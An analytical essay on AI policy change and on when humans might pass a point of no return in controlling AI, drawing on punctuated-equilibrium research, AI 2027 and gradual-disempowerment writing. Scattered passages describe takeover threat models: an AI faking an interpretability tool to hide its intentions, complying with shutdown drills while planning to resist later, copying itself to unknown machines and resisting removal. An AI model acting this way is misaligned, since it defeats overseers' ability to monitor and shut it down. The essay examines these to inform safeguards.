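Lindblom (1959), in *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, imagined an official responsible for inflation policy. In theory he could list every value at stake, from full employment to the protection of small savings, and compare every possible policy, including abolishing markets and abolishing all controls. This would take a huge amount of research. More realistically, he would aim to keep prices level, bear one or two other goals in mind, and compare a few familiar options that differ little from current policy.

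Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, give the usual reasons for expecting officials to change policy by small steps. Small mistakes are easy to reverse, and people can plan if they know roughly what next year's policy will be. American institutions can also block one another, so they have to compromise.

Lindblom thought small steps were wise as well as common. In a 1979 passage quoted in the blog post *Skilled Muddling* (2024), he argued that for complex problems, doing better usually means taking small steps more skilfully. That is sensible advice for most policies, but it is weaker for AI, because if a missing rule let people lose control permanently, nobody could add it the following year.

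### Long calm and sudden bursts

In a 1993 book, Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones set out punctuated equilibrium, the theory that policy changes little for long periods and then changes in bursts. Governments can attend to only a few problems at once, so they usually leave each of the others to a small group of officials, companies and specialists, who change little. A burst can begin when an event draws wider attention, or when opponents take the issue to another institution with power over it, such as a court or a state legislature. Each new participant attracts more attention, which brings in more participants.

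One of their main examples was American nuclear power. In the 1950s a single federal agency and one congressional committee largely controlled it, and most people associated it with progress. Its opponents later found allies in the courts, state governments and local councils. At the Shoreham plant, for example, a state governor closed a plant that federal regulators were about to license.

Policymakers' attention can shift without much new information. Jones and Baumgartner point out that plenty of information about problems at Abu Ghraib, the American-run prison in Iraq, was available before newspapers and broadcasters published photographs of the abuse. The photographs led policymakers to stop treating the subject as irrelevant.

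In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009) compare governments to tectonic plates. Friction holds the plates still while pressure builds, and then they slip. The size of the earthquake depends on the built-up pressure, not on a sudden final push. If policy works the same way, a fairly minor incident could set off a very large change.

### What budgets show

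Budgets are the easiest place to test the two theories, because governments record them in the same units every year. In its simplest form, incrementalism means that this year's policy (P) is last year's plus a random adjustment (e):

P(this year) = P(last year) + e

Each adjustment combines many independent pressures, some upwards and some downwards, and such combinations tend to follow a normal distribution, the bell curve that describes people's heights. Most people are near the average, a fair number are moderately tall or short, and nobody is four metres tall. Steady growth moves the curve without changing its shape. The typical American programme has grown by about 4% a year since 1947, so the curve would centre on 4% instead of zero.

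Baumgartner and Epp (2013), in *Explaining Punctuations*, examined 3,581 yearly changes in categories of US federal spending between 1947 and 2009. They found more tiny changes, more enormous ones and fewer in between than a normal distribution (a bell curve) would have. L-kurtosis, which measures how high a distribution's peak is and how fat its tails are, was 0.571 for these budgets, compared with 0.123 for a normal distribution.

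Incrementalists can easily explain the high peak, since it means that most changes were small. They have more trouble with the fat tails, because officials who only adjust last year's figure would hardly ever double or halve a programme. Medium-sized changes are also scarce, though they should be common if governments responded to problems in proportion as they grew. Instead, governments seem to have done almost nothing for years and then a great deal at once.

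Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues found the same pattern in Denmark and Belgium, and in elections and lawmaking as well as spending. None of their 32 sets of data was normal. Some of the L-kurtosis figures were:

| | United States | Denmark | Belgium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections (presidential in the US, parliamentary elsewhere) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Laws (for Denmark, bills and government reports) | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
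| Budgets | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.64 |

They think the figures rise towards budgets because more people have to agree before money moves, which adds friction.

*Heavy-Tailed Policy Changes* objects that fat tails could come from the inputs to policy, such as public opinion, which varies more in some periods than in others. A conference paper, *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium in Public* (2014), calls the fat tails "highly robust", but the objection is only about their cause. The comparison between rows is a better answer, because the same wars, recessions and opinions affect a country's elections, laws and budgets, so those inputs can't explain why budgets jump more.

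The table is also a limited guide to AI policy, which consists mostly of laws, rules and promises. American laws were no more punctuated than presidential elections, so the best evidence for jumps comes from spending. The figures for laws also count how many a country passes on each subject, so a burst could consist entirely of weak laws.

Spending jumps far more often on some subjects than on others. Baumgartner and Epp counted the largest 5% of rises and the largest 5% of cuts as jumps. Disaster relief had 26 of them and Social Security had none, because hurricane damage varies much more from year to year than the number of pensioners does. AI's abilities improve fairly steadily, but its accidents are more irregular, like hurricanes.

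### Who has tested this on AI

Hardly anyone has tested either theory on AI law, and the method used to study budgets probably couldn't do so. Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues warn that their approach may not work for a single subject, where one outside shock can dominate the data. AI law also has only a few years of history.

The closest studies cover parts of the process. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* analysed 63 federal documents on AI strategy from 2016 to 2020 using a different theory, multiple streams, which grew out of the garbage can model and holds that policy changes when a problem, a solution and political will happen to coincide. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) studied how policymakers' attention is influenced by the public and by rival ways of presenting AI as an economic, geopolitical or ethical matter. *How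 New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) examined how an apparently bipartisan issue became partisan and how people choose which policy community to take it to, a choice that is close to a change of venue. All of these studies predate the incidents of 2026.

### The record since 2023

| Date | Measure | Does it bind AI developers? |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | President Biden's executive order on AI | Partly, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
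| August 2024 | The European Union's AI Act enters into force | Yes, in stages |
| September 2025 | California's Senate Bill 53 | Yes, from January 2026 |
| Spring 2026 | New York's RAISE Act reaches its final form | Yes, from January 2027 |
| July 2026 | The EU postpones the Act's duties for high-risk systems | It delays a binding rule |
| 25 September 2026 | The US and China announce a dialogue on AI | No |
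| 29 September 2026 | White House accord with AI companies | No |
| November 2026 | New US export rules for AI chips | No, they cover the chip trade |

The EU's AI Act is the best candidate for a jump. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, and legislators were still negotiating when ChatGPT drew the world's attention to AI. They then added duties for general-purpose models that were not in the proposal. Changes since then have been adjustments. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, will start in December 2027 and August 2028 instead of August 2026 and August 2027. The same amendment added a ban on AI-generated intimate imagery.

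American states have moved in small steps, much as Lindblom would expect. California's governor vetoed a broad safety bill in 2024. The following year he signed a narrower one that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's law largely follows California's and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026).

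Biden's executive order shows how little some changes in policy settle. It took one signature to create and one to cancel.

### After the summer of 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face and the incidents around it are a reasonable test of the two theories, because they were sudden and attracted a lot of attention. Under punctuated equilibrium we would expect a burst of binding law, and under incrementalism, adjustments to existing policy.

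So far, the evidence fits small steps better than sudden jumps. The EU's delay took effect two weeks after the break-in, but legislators had agreed on it earlier. By mid-September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Eleven had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

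The two agreements of late September, one international and one national, require very little. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) describes talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but neither country has to limit anything under them. Four days later Trump signed an accord with the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. It is voluntary and relies mainly on internal and external auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The White House has since told frontier developers to hire external auditors by 31 December.

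The binding American rules that autumn followed a different scandal. On 29 October the *New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials considered a business associate of Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, to be a Chinese intelligence asset. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 16 November the Commerce Department moved against a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres, and a week later put seven Asian companies on its list of restricted buyers. The department could act within weeks because it already controlled chip exports and only had to extend its rules. No agency has an equivalent law for AI models that misbehave.

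However, attention has shifted in the way that, under punctuated equilibrium theory, precedes a burst of policy change. In the November elections Democrats won both houses of Congress, and 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures restricting data centres. Some of this is about electricity bills rather than control of AI. But Pew's measure of concern had barely moved since 2023, so people who were already worried seem to have begun voting on the issue.

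Which House committees will handle AI is still in dispute. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, hasn't ruled out a special committee on AI. Lau and colleagues note reports that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions. A sudden jump in policy would break up these leaders' control of the issue.

The bills have also become much stronger. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

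- The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and test models before internal as well as public use. The government could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require a minimum level of human oversight.

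None of the three had passed by early December. Only the SAFE draft had sponsors from both parties, and Trump, who could veto any of them, still dislikes anything that might slow the industry.

### Why it is too early to say

The latest of these events came less than five months after the break-in. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, but it took 22 months after the collapse of Lehman Brothers in 2008 to pass the Dodd-Frank Act, its main reform of banking. If AI legislation took as long as Dodd-Frank, a burst of new laws could come as late as spring 2028 and still count as a response to the summer of 2026.

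The change of power in Congress isn't strong evidence that a burst of policy change is near. Baumgartner and Epp found that jumps made up 10.12% of spending changes in a new president's first budget and 10.04% in later ones. Their unfinished work suggested that changes of governing party made little difference either. Phil Aroneanu, who campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, told AP that when opposition to regulation breaks, "it's going to break dramatically". He may be right, but as a campaigner he has an incentive to say so.

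It is also hard to define a jump. Jones and Baumgartner note that the same change can look trivial to one person and huge to another. They avoid the argument by studying thousands of changes together, which is impossible with a single case, so it is better to choose a test in advance. For example, a federal law that lets an agency stop a model would be a jump, while a law that requires only reports and audits would be a small step beyond California's. This test is imperfect, because the government froze Anthropic's Fable model in June without such a law. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect write the administration's current approach into law, which an incrementalist could fairly call a small step.

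### What long inaction tells us

Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that Congress will never pass a strong AI law. If one is coming, she expects it to pass suddenly, with a 10% chance each year. Five years then go by without a law. There was a 59% chance of that even if a law was coming, so she should raise her estimate that Congress will never pass one only from 50% to about 63%.

An observer should conclude much more from years of inaction if policy moves by steady steps. A Congress willing to act would then have perhaps an 80% chance of doing something noticeable each year, and only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of doing nothing for five years. Five years of inaction would therefore nearly prove that Congress was unwilling. People who point to years of failed bills as proof that governments won't control AI are assuming that policy moves by steady steps, and the evidence from budgets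 is mostly against that.

The figures in this example are invented, and years of inaction are still some evidence. Baumgartner and Epp say that attention makes dramatic change possible but not certain. A jump can also go in the wrong direction, since half the jumps they counted were cuts. Somewhat reassuringly, governments in the three-country study seemed to move into new subjects faster than they dropped old ones.

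A sudden round of legislation is also likely to deal with whatever caused the alarm. After a break-in, legislators can easily agree on security rules and incident reports. If people are losing control because companies hand over a little more work to AI each month, there may be no photograph or break-in to prompt new laws. The SAFE draft is unusual because its power to require human oversight would cover this kind of loss. But most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, so if Congress passed it on the first day of the new session in January 2027, they would start in the summer of 2028.

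## Where a point of no return would fall

A law that takes effect in the summer of 2028 helps only if people can still change course then. In *The date of AI Takeover*, written in 2020, five years before *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo argued that people making plans about AI usually had the wrong date in mind. They focused on when an AI would control the world politically, giving humans orders and monopolising violence. He thought they should focus on when people trying to reduce the risk would lose most of their ability to do so, which could be years earlier.

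Kokotajlo was thinking partly of careers. Suppose an AI takes power in 2040, but the last good chance to prevent this comes in 2032. Someone who starts ten years of training in 2026 will be ready in 2036, before the takeover but four years too late to help prevent it. Toby Ord, whom Kokotajlo quotes, makes the same point about climate change, where the harm can come long after the last chance to avoid it.

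Kokotajlo gave three examples of how it could be too late while humans still seemed to be in charge:

- A developer has a superhuman AI agent that is still confined. Nobody knows how to align it, other developers will soon build their own, and there isn't enough time to convince them of the danger. They will release misaligned systems, and only another misaligned system could oppose them. The conquest might still take years.
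- Many weak, specialised AI systems have spread through the economy and are improving much faster than safety techniques. They make so much money that the political opposition to slowing them down, or keeping them out of powerful positions, is too strong to overcome.
- AI is good at persuasion and not much else. It has made every subject so tribal that nobody can get governments or AI developers to take the risk seriously.

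Only the first example needs an AI that could defeat humanity. The second is close to gradual disempowerment, and the third could happen with fairly limited technology. Kokotajlo added that influence might fade over several years instead of vanishing in a day, and that this might already have begun. So his argument doesn't favour the view that control depends on a few decisions, even though his essay's title refers to a date.

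### Who is acting, and with what

A commenter on *The date of AI Takeover* objected that a point of no return makes sense only relative to some means of intervening. Suppose someone wants to catch a falling ball in a net. The ball speeds up as it falls, so a weak net might catch it only up to two seconds into the fall, while a net twice as strong would work up to four. The point of no return depends on the net, so it would make no sense to work out that moment first and then use it to decide how strong a net to buy.

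The same commenter doubted that influence over AI works simply enough to have one such moment. People may have lost some of it in 1960, when Norbert Wiener didn't drop everything to work on the problem, and some when OpenAI launched. On this view people lose influence continuously, and a "point of no return" is at best a rough summary.

Kokotajlo replied that he had defined the point relative to a "we", a group of people who have some influence now. Influence lost earlier doesn't count, and the point comes when the group's remaining influence is mostly gone. This is a fair answer, but it means that different groups have different points of no return. A claim such as "the point of no return is 2029" is incomplete without naming the group and what it could do before then. "Mostly" is also vague, because it sets no exact threshold for how much influence must be lost.

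Gabriel Alfour, who writes about the geopolitics of AI, distinguishes a "hard" point of no return from a "soft" one. The hard point comes when AI systems can stop humans from turning them off. The soft point comes when humans no longer want to turn them off, perhaps because the systems have become part of the economy, the armed forces or people's romantic lives. He thinks the soft point will probably come first and will be about as hard to recover from.

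A reader objected that it is odd to call the loss of political will a point of no return, because political will rises and falls. Even if nobody wants to stop AI this year, a Chinese leader could change his mind next year, or mass unemployment could bring opponents of AI to power. Alfour replied that he meant a stage at which AI interests have captured so much of society that no independent will to govern remains. That stage would be a point of no return, but this is a much stronger claim than saying that nobody currently wants to act, and the two situations could look the same to observers for years.

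### A model of the cost of turning back

Suppose a country could stop relying on AI today at a cost of $10 billion, mostly by hiring people and reviving old systems. The cost doubles every six months as skilled staff leave and companies build new services on top of the AI. After t months it is

C(t) = 10 × 2^(t/6)

The country's leaders would pay up to $40 billion to turn back, so reversal stops being possible at month 12, when the cost passes that amount. Suppose a scandal, such as a blackout caused by an AI system, makes them willing to pay $120 billion.

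| Month | Cost of reversal ($ billion) | Possible if leaders will pay 40? | Possible if leaders will pay 120? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| 12 | 40 | Only just | Yes |
| 15 | 57 | No | Yes |
| 21.5 | 120 | No | Only just |
| 24 | 160 | No | No |

If the scandal happens at month 15, the leaders can still turn back. If it happens at month 24, they are willing to pay just as much, but turning back now costs $160 billion, which is too much. A scandal of that size could lead them to turn back only if it happened by about month 21.5.

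It is hard to date a point of no return in advance. Suppose two countries are identical at month 13. One has a scandal at month 15 and turns back, and the other never has one. Historians would say that the second country passed its point of no return at month 12 and that the first didn't, although nobody could have told them apart at month 13. To name the date in advance, a forecaster would need to know how quickly turning back is getting harder and how much difficulty people would accept after events that haven't happened yet.

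In the model, tripling the leaders' willingness to pay delays the limit by only nine and a half months. If the cost doubled every year instead of every six months, the two limits would move from months 12 and 21.5 to months 24 and 43. Public alarm can also fade. If the amount leaders were willing to pay jumped to $120 billion at month 15 and then fell by $10 billion a month, they would have about three and a half months to act, instead of six and a half if it stayed there.

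These numbers are all invented, and the real cost might not grow smoothly. It could even fall, for instance if a more trustworthy AI became available as a replacement. One reason to expect compounding growth is the "self-reinforcing dependence" that *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes, in which AI sets the pace of operations and people then need more AI to keep up. A scandal can make people willing to pay more, as Chernobyl did on Long Island.

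In *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, puts the chance of a "warning shot" before the point of no return at 50%. He means an AI disaster or near-disaster that frightens people as much as terrorism did after 11 September or COVID did in March 2020. Today's AI systems fail erratically, he argues, so one might do something horrible before it is clever enough to wait. An AI that expects its developer to replace it soon might also gamble on an early takeover attempt. On the other hand, people will probably be slow to give AI control of dangerous systems, a superintelligent AI in a laboratory would know to lie low, and companies could dismiss small failures as ordinary bugs.

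The Hugging Face break-in probably wasn't a warning shot by this standard, since Congress had passed no strong AI law almost five months later. Even a real warning shot might come barely in time. In the model, a scandal at month 21 would leave the leaders about two weeks to act.

### Technical, economic and political limits

In the model, people can always turn back if they devote enough resources to it. In some cases, no amount would be enough, for example if an AI system had copied itself to thousands of unknown machines and resisted removal. This section separates three limits that people could pass at different times.

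| Limit | People have passed it when | What might let them return |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | They order a shutdown and the system keeps running | A new way to find and disable every copy |
| Economic | The shutdown works, but they can't manage without the system for as long as it takes to replace it | Time to rebuild skills and spare capacity |
| Political | They could shut the system down and cope without it, but nobody with the power to order this will do so | A scandal, an election or an agreement with competitors |

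*Superintelligence Strategy* gives examples of the economic and political limits. Essential infrastructure and markets could become so entangled with AI that removing it would risk collapse, while people lose the skills to take over again. A government might also keep its automated defences because it would be less safe without them. The paper describes this happening through "small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money. The military case is partly political because the danger of giving up automated weapons depends on whether other countries keep theirs.

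The political limit can apply even when a shutdown would cause little disruption. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model when it released GPT-5, then brought it back for paying users because people liked it. The shutdown had worked and a replacement was available. This was a commercial decision with little at stake for human control, but if officials became equally attached to their AI advisers, switching those off would be much harder.

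Passing the political limit is dangerous mainly because of what can happen while nobody is willing to act. If leaders refuse to stop for ten years and then change their minds, the refusal was a damaging delay if a shutdown still works and the country can survive it. If the economic or technical limit has passed in the meantime, the refusal was permanent in effect. So the objectors are right that political will can return, but it may return too late to achieve anything.

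### Dates in AI 2027 and in gradual disempowerment

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues put the committee's vote in October 2027 and write that December was probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future. The two-month gap helps distinguish the vote from the point of no return.

In December, the technical point of no return hasn't passed. Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup, but it considers this risky because humans could probably still "pull the plug" if they tried, and they still have the lead in physical power, including nuclear weapons. So it prefers to entrench itself further through the existing political system. Within a few months, the officials who use it will feel that losing it would be like losing a best friend and having to work without a laptop. In December, the ability to switch Agent-5 off still restrains it even though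 nobody uses that ability, but people are quickly becoming less willing to use it.

The date also depends on who is acting. The engineers who could have kept OpenBrain's models thinking in English lost their best chance in March, when the company adopted neuralese. The safety team, whose position is closest to that of Kokotajlo's "we", reached the point of no return with the October vote, because afterwards they could only hope that the fixes had worked. The President had a good chance in November, when China offered a treaty. If the safety team had never caught Agent-4, there would have been no vote, and the last good chance might have been an earlier choice about how much computing power to spend on checking it.

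The October vote is the point of no return for some of these people, but others have later opportunities. This only slightly weakens the claim that a single vote would settle the future, because in the story those opportunities last just two months and the people who have them are under Agent-5's influence.

Forecast dates are tentative. Kokotajlo's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* is subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Alexander gives only a rough date for the point of no return, around the late 2030s or early 2040s in the scenario he thinks most likely. He defines it as the time when humans would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them, either because it could do that immediately or because it controlled too much of the government and economy for people to change course.

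He estimates the gap between this point and the arrival of AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, giving a 25% chance that it will be under three years, 50% that it will be under ten and 75% that it will be under fifty. So even if he knew when such AI would arrive, he would think it quite possible that the point lay decades later. He calls the estimate a "hand-wavey attempt" to combine his other guesses. A broad range seems more realistic than a single month, because the point depends on how widely people use AI as well as on how capable it is.

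Gradual disempowerment has no dated point of no return like December 2027. Kulveit and colleagues leave open where the thresholds lie. Humans might never lose the technical ability to shut the systems down, because the systems could go on obeying their owners. Parliament could still order a shutdown, but it would also stop the payments that most citizens live on.

In this account, dependence can also reduce what people are willing to pay to turn back. Suppose that in the model, voters come to rely on AI profits for their income, so leaders would pay at most $20 billion to turn back instead of $40 billion. The limit would then fall at month 6 instead of month 12. Different groups would also reach their limits at different times. Clerks might lose most of their influence in the first decade, while shareholders kept theirs for several more decades. A single date for when "humanity" lost control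 would hide these differences.

### What people could measure beforehand

People could measure how long it takes to shut a system down, as long as they count from when something goes wrong. OpenAI first noticed signs of the Hugging Face attack eight days after it began, so even a ten-minute shutdown would have come too late. The total should include the time needed to notice a problem, agree on what to do and confirm that every copy has stopped, including those on customers' machines. OpenAI's kill switch failed in September, which is a good reason to test such switches before an emergency.

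Another measure is how long an organisation can work without its AI compared with how long it would take to replace that AI. If the grocery distributor in the earlier example had measured both every year, it would have seen the first time shrink and the second grow while it still had enough planners to respond. Frontier developers don't appear to publish figures like these for their own work.

Replacing AI with people may get slower the longer people put it off. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) gives a mathematical model in which people regain a skill more slowly the less of it they have left. To simplify, suppose each month of practice adds a tenth to whatever skill remains. A workforce with half its skill left needs about seven months to recover fully, but one with only 1% left needs about four years. In the paper's model, a society that delegates a skill for a decade would need centuries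 of practice without AI to recover it. The model also has a threshold of AI capability, beyond which a small improvement in the AI causes a sudden large loss of human skill.

The centuries-long recovery follows from the model's assumptions, and nobody has observed anything like it. People can learn from books, recordings and foreign experts even if nobody around them has the skill, which should speed up recovery a lot. But the paper makes testable predictions, including that people would regain skills after losing the AI much more slowly than they lost them while using it. Its proposed "fire drills", in which people regularly work without the AI, would provide some of the evidence and also maintain skills.

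*AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) argues that proving a model correct in every situation becomes increasingly intractable, so the important question is whether several separate technical and procedural barriers stand between the system and irreversible power. A bank, for example, could count how many independent checks would have to fail before its AI could make a transfer that nobody could recover. If the number fell from four to one over three years, the bank would be closer to a point of no return even if nothing had gone wrong. Four copies of the same model would not count as four independent checks, because they could all make the same mistake.

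Economic growth is a poor warning sign. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argues that an AI takeover might happen before GDP accelerates, so a government that waited for a boom could act too late. *AI Loss of Control Risk: Indications & Warning* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) borrows its subtitle from intelligence work, where the term means watching for signs that an enemy is about to attack. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) with the three, their framework would track warning signs of loss of control and pass them to policymakers before the point of no return.

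These measures concern the technical and economic limits. The political limit is harder to measure, because people don't know what they would give up after a disaster until one happens. Pollsters could ask them, but answers about an imaginary blackout are a weak guide to how voters or ministers would behave during a real one.

### Why it may be clear only afterwards

A point of no return could pass on a day when very little happens. In *AI 2027*, December is the last month of plausible human control, and it is a time of "incredible optimism", with a booming economy, friendlier politics and impressive new apps. People remember earlier warnings about AI-enabled bioweapons and stock market crashes that never came true, so they ignore the few who say that an AI called Agent-5 is gathering power. The narrator can identify December as the last chance only in hindsight.

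An AI system might also tamper with the measurements. In a fictional scenario, Agent-5 builds a fake tool for reading the thoughts of AI models. The tool gives accurate results in every test case but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless, and people who suspect a trick sound like conspiracy theorists. The scenario shows a real weakness in any warning system that runs on the AI it is supposed to watch. OpenAI already uses AI to test whether other AI can escape.

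Drills in which people work without the AI would be harder to fake, because observers could see whether a port was unloading its ships, so they would give fairly good warning of the economic limit. They would give much less warning of the technical one, because a misaligned system that wanted to keep people's trust would let them switch it off in every drill and resist only when it expected to win.

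## What each view recommends

If a port switched its AI system off for a day, its managers would learn how much they depended on it, but not whether the system was waiting for a better moment to resist. Most safety measures similarly work well against one way of losing control and badly against the other. People who disagree about how humans would lose control therefore disagree about where to spend money and political effort.

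### Preparing for a few large choices

If control depends on a few decisions, people should settle as much as they can beforehand. The usual tool is an if-then commitment, in which a developer promises that if its model shows a certain dangerous ability, it will add specific safeguards or stop. A good commitment names the person who decides, a deputy, a deadline, and what happens if nobody decides in time. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alerts includes most of these elements. Developers' promises about when they would stop building more capable models are much vaguer.

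The people who decide also need evidence from someone who gains nothing from a launch. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier developer host embedded evaluators. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, they would check whether a company follows its stated practices, report incidents, and assess its training processes as well as its finished models. What would happen after a bad report is less clear. Zvi doubts that audits would have real consequences. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's law and kept its own policy alongside it, so a company could satisfy the law with a document that doesn't guide its decisions.

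In June 2026, two members of Congress drafted the Great American AI Act, which would give auditors more power. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that the bill would make frontier developers hire licensed auditors to judge whether a company's precautions were adequate and whether it followed them. The draft didn't oblige companies to act on the auditors' advice, but an aide to one sponsor said the final version would.

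A vote to stop a model is useless if nobody can carry it out, so a shutdown plan should list every running copy, including those on customers' machines, and the people who can shut each one down. Hospitals and power companies that use the model need instructions for the first day without it. The plan should also set the terms for restarting, because a company that writes them during a pause will be under pressure to end the pause. Engineers can also contain AI systems with measures such as isolated networks and automatic monitors, which may give the people in charge more time.

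International agreements are the largest of these measures. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents its "Plan A" as a detailed story, which the group offers as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders in the meantime. Without the deal, AI would have fully automated AI research in 2030. Companies share everything except their models' weights, Axios reports, so outsiders can check their work. The two countries count each other's chips and install devices in each other's data centres to enforce limits on training. They also place their newest computers where the other side could destroy them, so neither gains much by breaking the deal.

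The pause could continue indefinitely if nobody learned to align AI. In their summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox write that, as things stand, he doesn't expect people to solve the alignment problem in time.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, published a draft treaty in 2025. It would restrict large training runs and dangerous research until people could develop superintelligence safely. They acknowledge that it would sacrifice some useful AI and America's technological lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors, but they think racing would be worse.

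Both plans need governments to cooperate far more than they do now. Semafor's *View* says Plan A reads a bit like a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says that America makes only good choices in the story, while other countries pursue their own interests and sometimes try to thwart it. Alexander says Plan A is meant as a minimum standard, so that people can ask whether a politician's proposal would lead to an outcome as good. That is a fair use for the plan, but it doesn't make the 2029 deal more likely.

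### Preparing for drift

If control erodes through small choices, people may never meet to decide whether to give it up, so precautions have to work all the time. Kulveit and colleagues propose measures that would help, such as the share of corporate decisions that AI makes. Whoever publishes these figures should compare each one with a fixed year as well as the previous year, to guard against shifting baselines.

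Permissions could also expire unless somebody asks to renew them, whereas an AI system now usually keeps a permission until somebody objects. A company that gave its agents 600 one-year permissions would have to review about 50 a month, which takes 17 hours at 20 minutes each. With 6,000 permissions, the reviews would take 167 hours a month, and the reviewer would probably start approving nearly every renewal, like the Claude Code users who approved nearly every prompt. Expiry therefore suits the most powerful permissions, such as spending money or changing live systems.

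The reviewer should also see the total number of permissions, because renewing any one looks as harmless as granting it did. If the company allowed only 40 powerful permissions, a team that wanted another would have to name one to give up, and someone would have to compare the two.

Regular practice keeps people able to work without the system. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because relying on automatic systems could weaken their ability to recover from an emergency. The grocery distributor that couldn't switch off its planning system could likewise have had people plan deliveries for 20 of its 400 shops every week. Those planners couldn't have run the whole network the morning after a shutdown, but they could have taught others to plan deliveries.

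Some jobs could be reserved for people. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting AI's autonomy in some fields and restricting its ownership of assets. They also suggest taxing AI revenue, partly to pay for human participation in important sectors. These rules would be easiest to keep where competition is weakest. A freight company that requires human approval may lose customers, but a court with human judges won't lose its cases to a faster court. Police and military jobs are probably the most important to reserve for people, because people can refuse an order.

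Reserving a job for a person does little to preserve human control if that person can't reject what the AI produces. For example, a judge who signs 200 AI-drafted rulings a day has lost most of the authority that comes with the job.

### If the other view is right

A rule triggered by large changes can miss a series of small ones. Suppose a developer's board must vote whenever a new model scores at least 20% higher than the previous one. If the developer releases ten models, each 4% better than the last, the tenth will be 48% better than the model it started with, and the board will never have voted. Comparing each model with the original would trigger a vote at the fifth release. But even that rule would not require a vote if the developer kept the same model and gave it more authority every month, and evaluators could truthfully report that the developer had followed all its rules.

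The treaty and Plan A would do better against drift. The most extreme version of gradual disempowerment needs AI that can replace nearly all human work, so a limit on AI's capabilities also limits how far the process can go. However, existing systems can already do a lot, and under Plan A they keep improving for a decade. Semafor notes that Plan A's scenario includes unprecedented economic growth and rejects the idea that replacing human labour leads to economic ruin. Rodriguez and Cox describe a future in which people's material needs are more than met but the social upheaval is "bewildering and scary". People in that world could be rich and still lose their influence, so they would need the precautions against drift even if the deal held.

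Those precautions could be nearly useless against a sudden break. In *AI 2027*, humans lose their last plausible chance of keeping control in December, and an annual report on human influence might not come out until the following spring. If permissions last a year and start on different dates, the average one has six months left when a system turns out to be dangerous, so people also need a way to withdraw permissions immediately. Human judges, generals and ministers could all keep their jobs while a misaligned system chose what evidence they saw.

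### Where the recommendations conflict

The two sets of measures mostly compete for attention, and a careful government could adopt both. But some of the advice is contradictory.

One conflict is over whether to wait for more evidence. Karnofsky (2024) writes in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI* that policymakers who act too early may design bad rules that obstruct progress, while those who act too late may tolerate great danger. Research that settled the matter could easily take decades. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor write that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

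Whether to wait depends partly on how quickly it gets harder to turn back. In the earlier model, it would cost a country $10 billion to stop relying on AI today and $40 billion to stop in a year. Suppose there is an even chance that this reliance is dangerous, and that researchers will know for certain in a year. If the country waits, it will pay the $40 billion only if the reliance is dangerous, so waiting has an expected cost of $20 billion and the country should stop now. If the cost instead doubles every two years, it will be about $14 billion after a year, and waiting has an expected cost of only $7 billion, which is less than the cost of stopping now.

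These numbers are invented, and they leave out harm during the year and the risk that leaders won't act even when they know. But they show why the two views lead to opposite advice. Someone who expects a few decisive moments may think people can save their effort for those moments, provided they recognise them in time, while someone who expects drift thinks control gets harder to regain every month.

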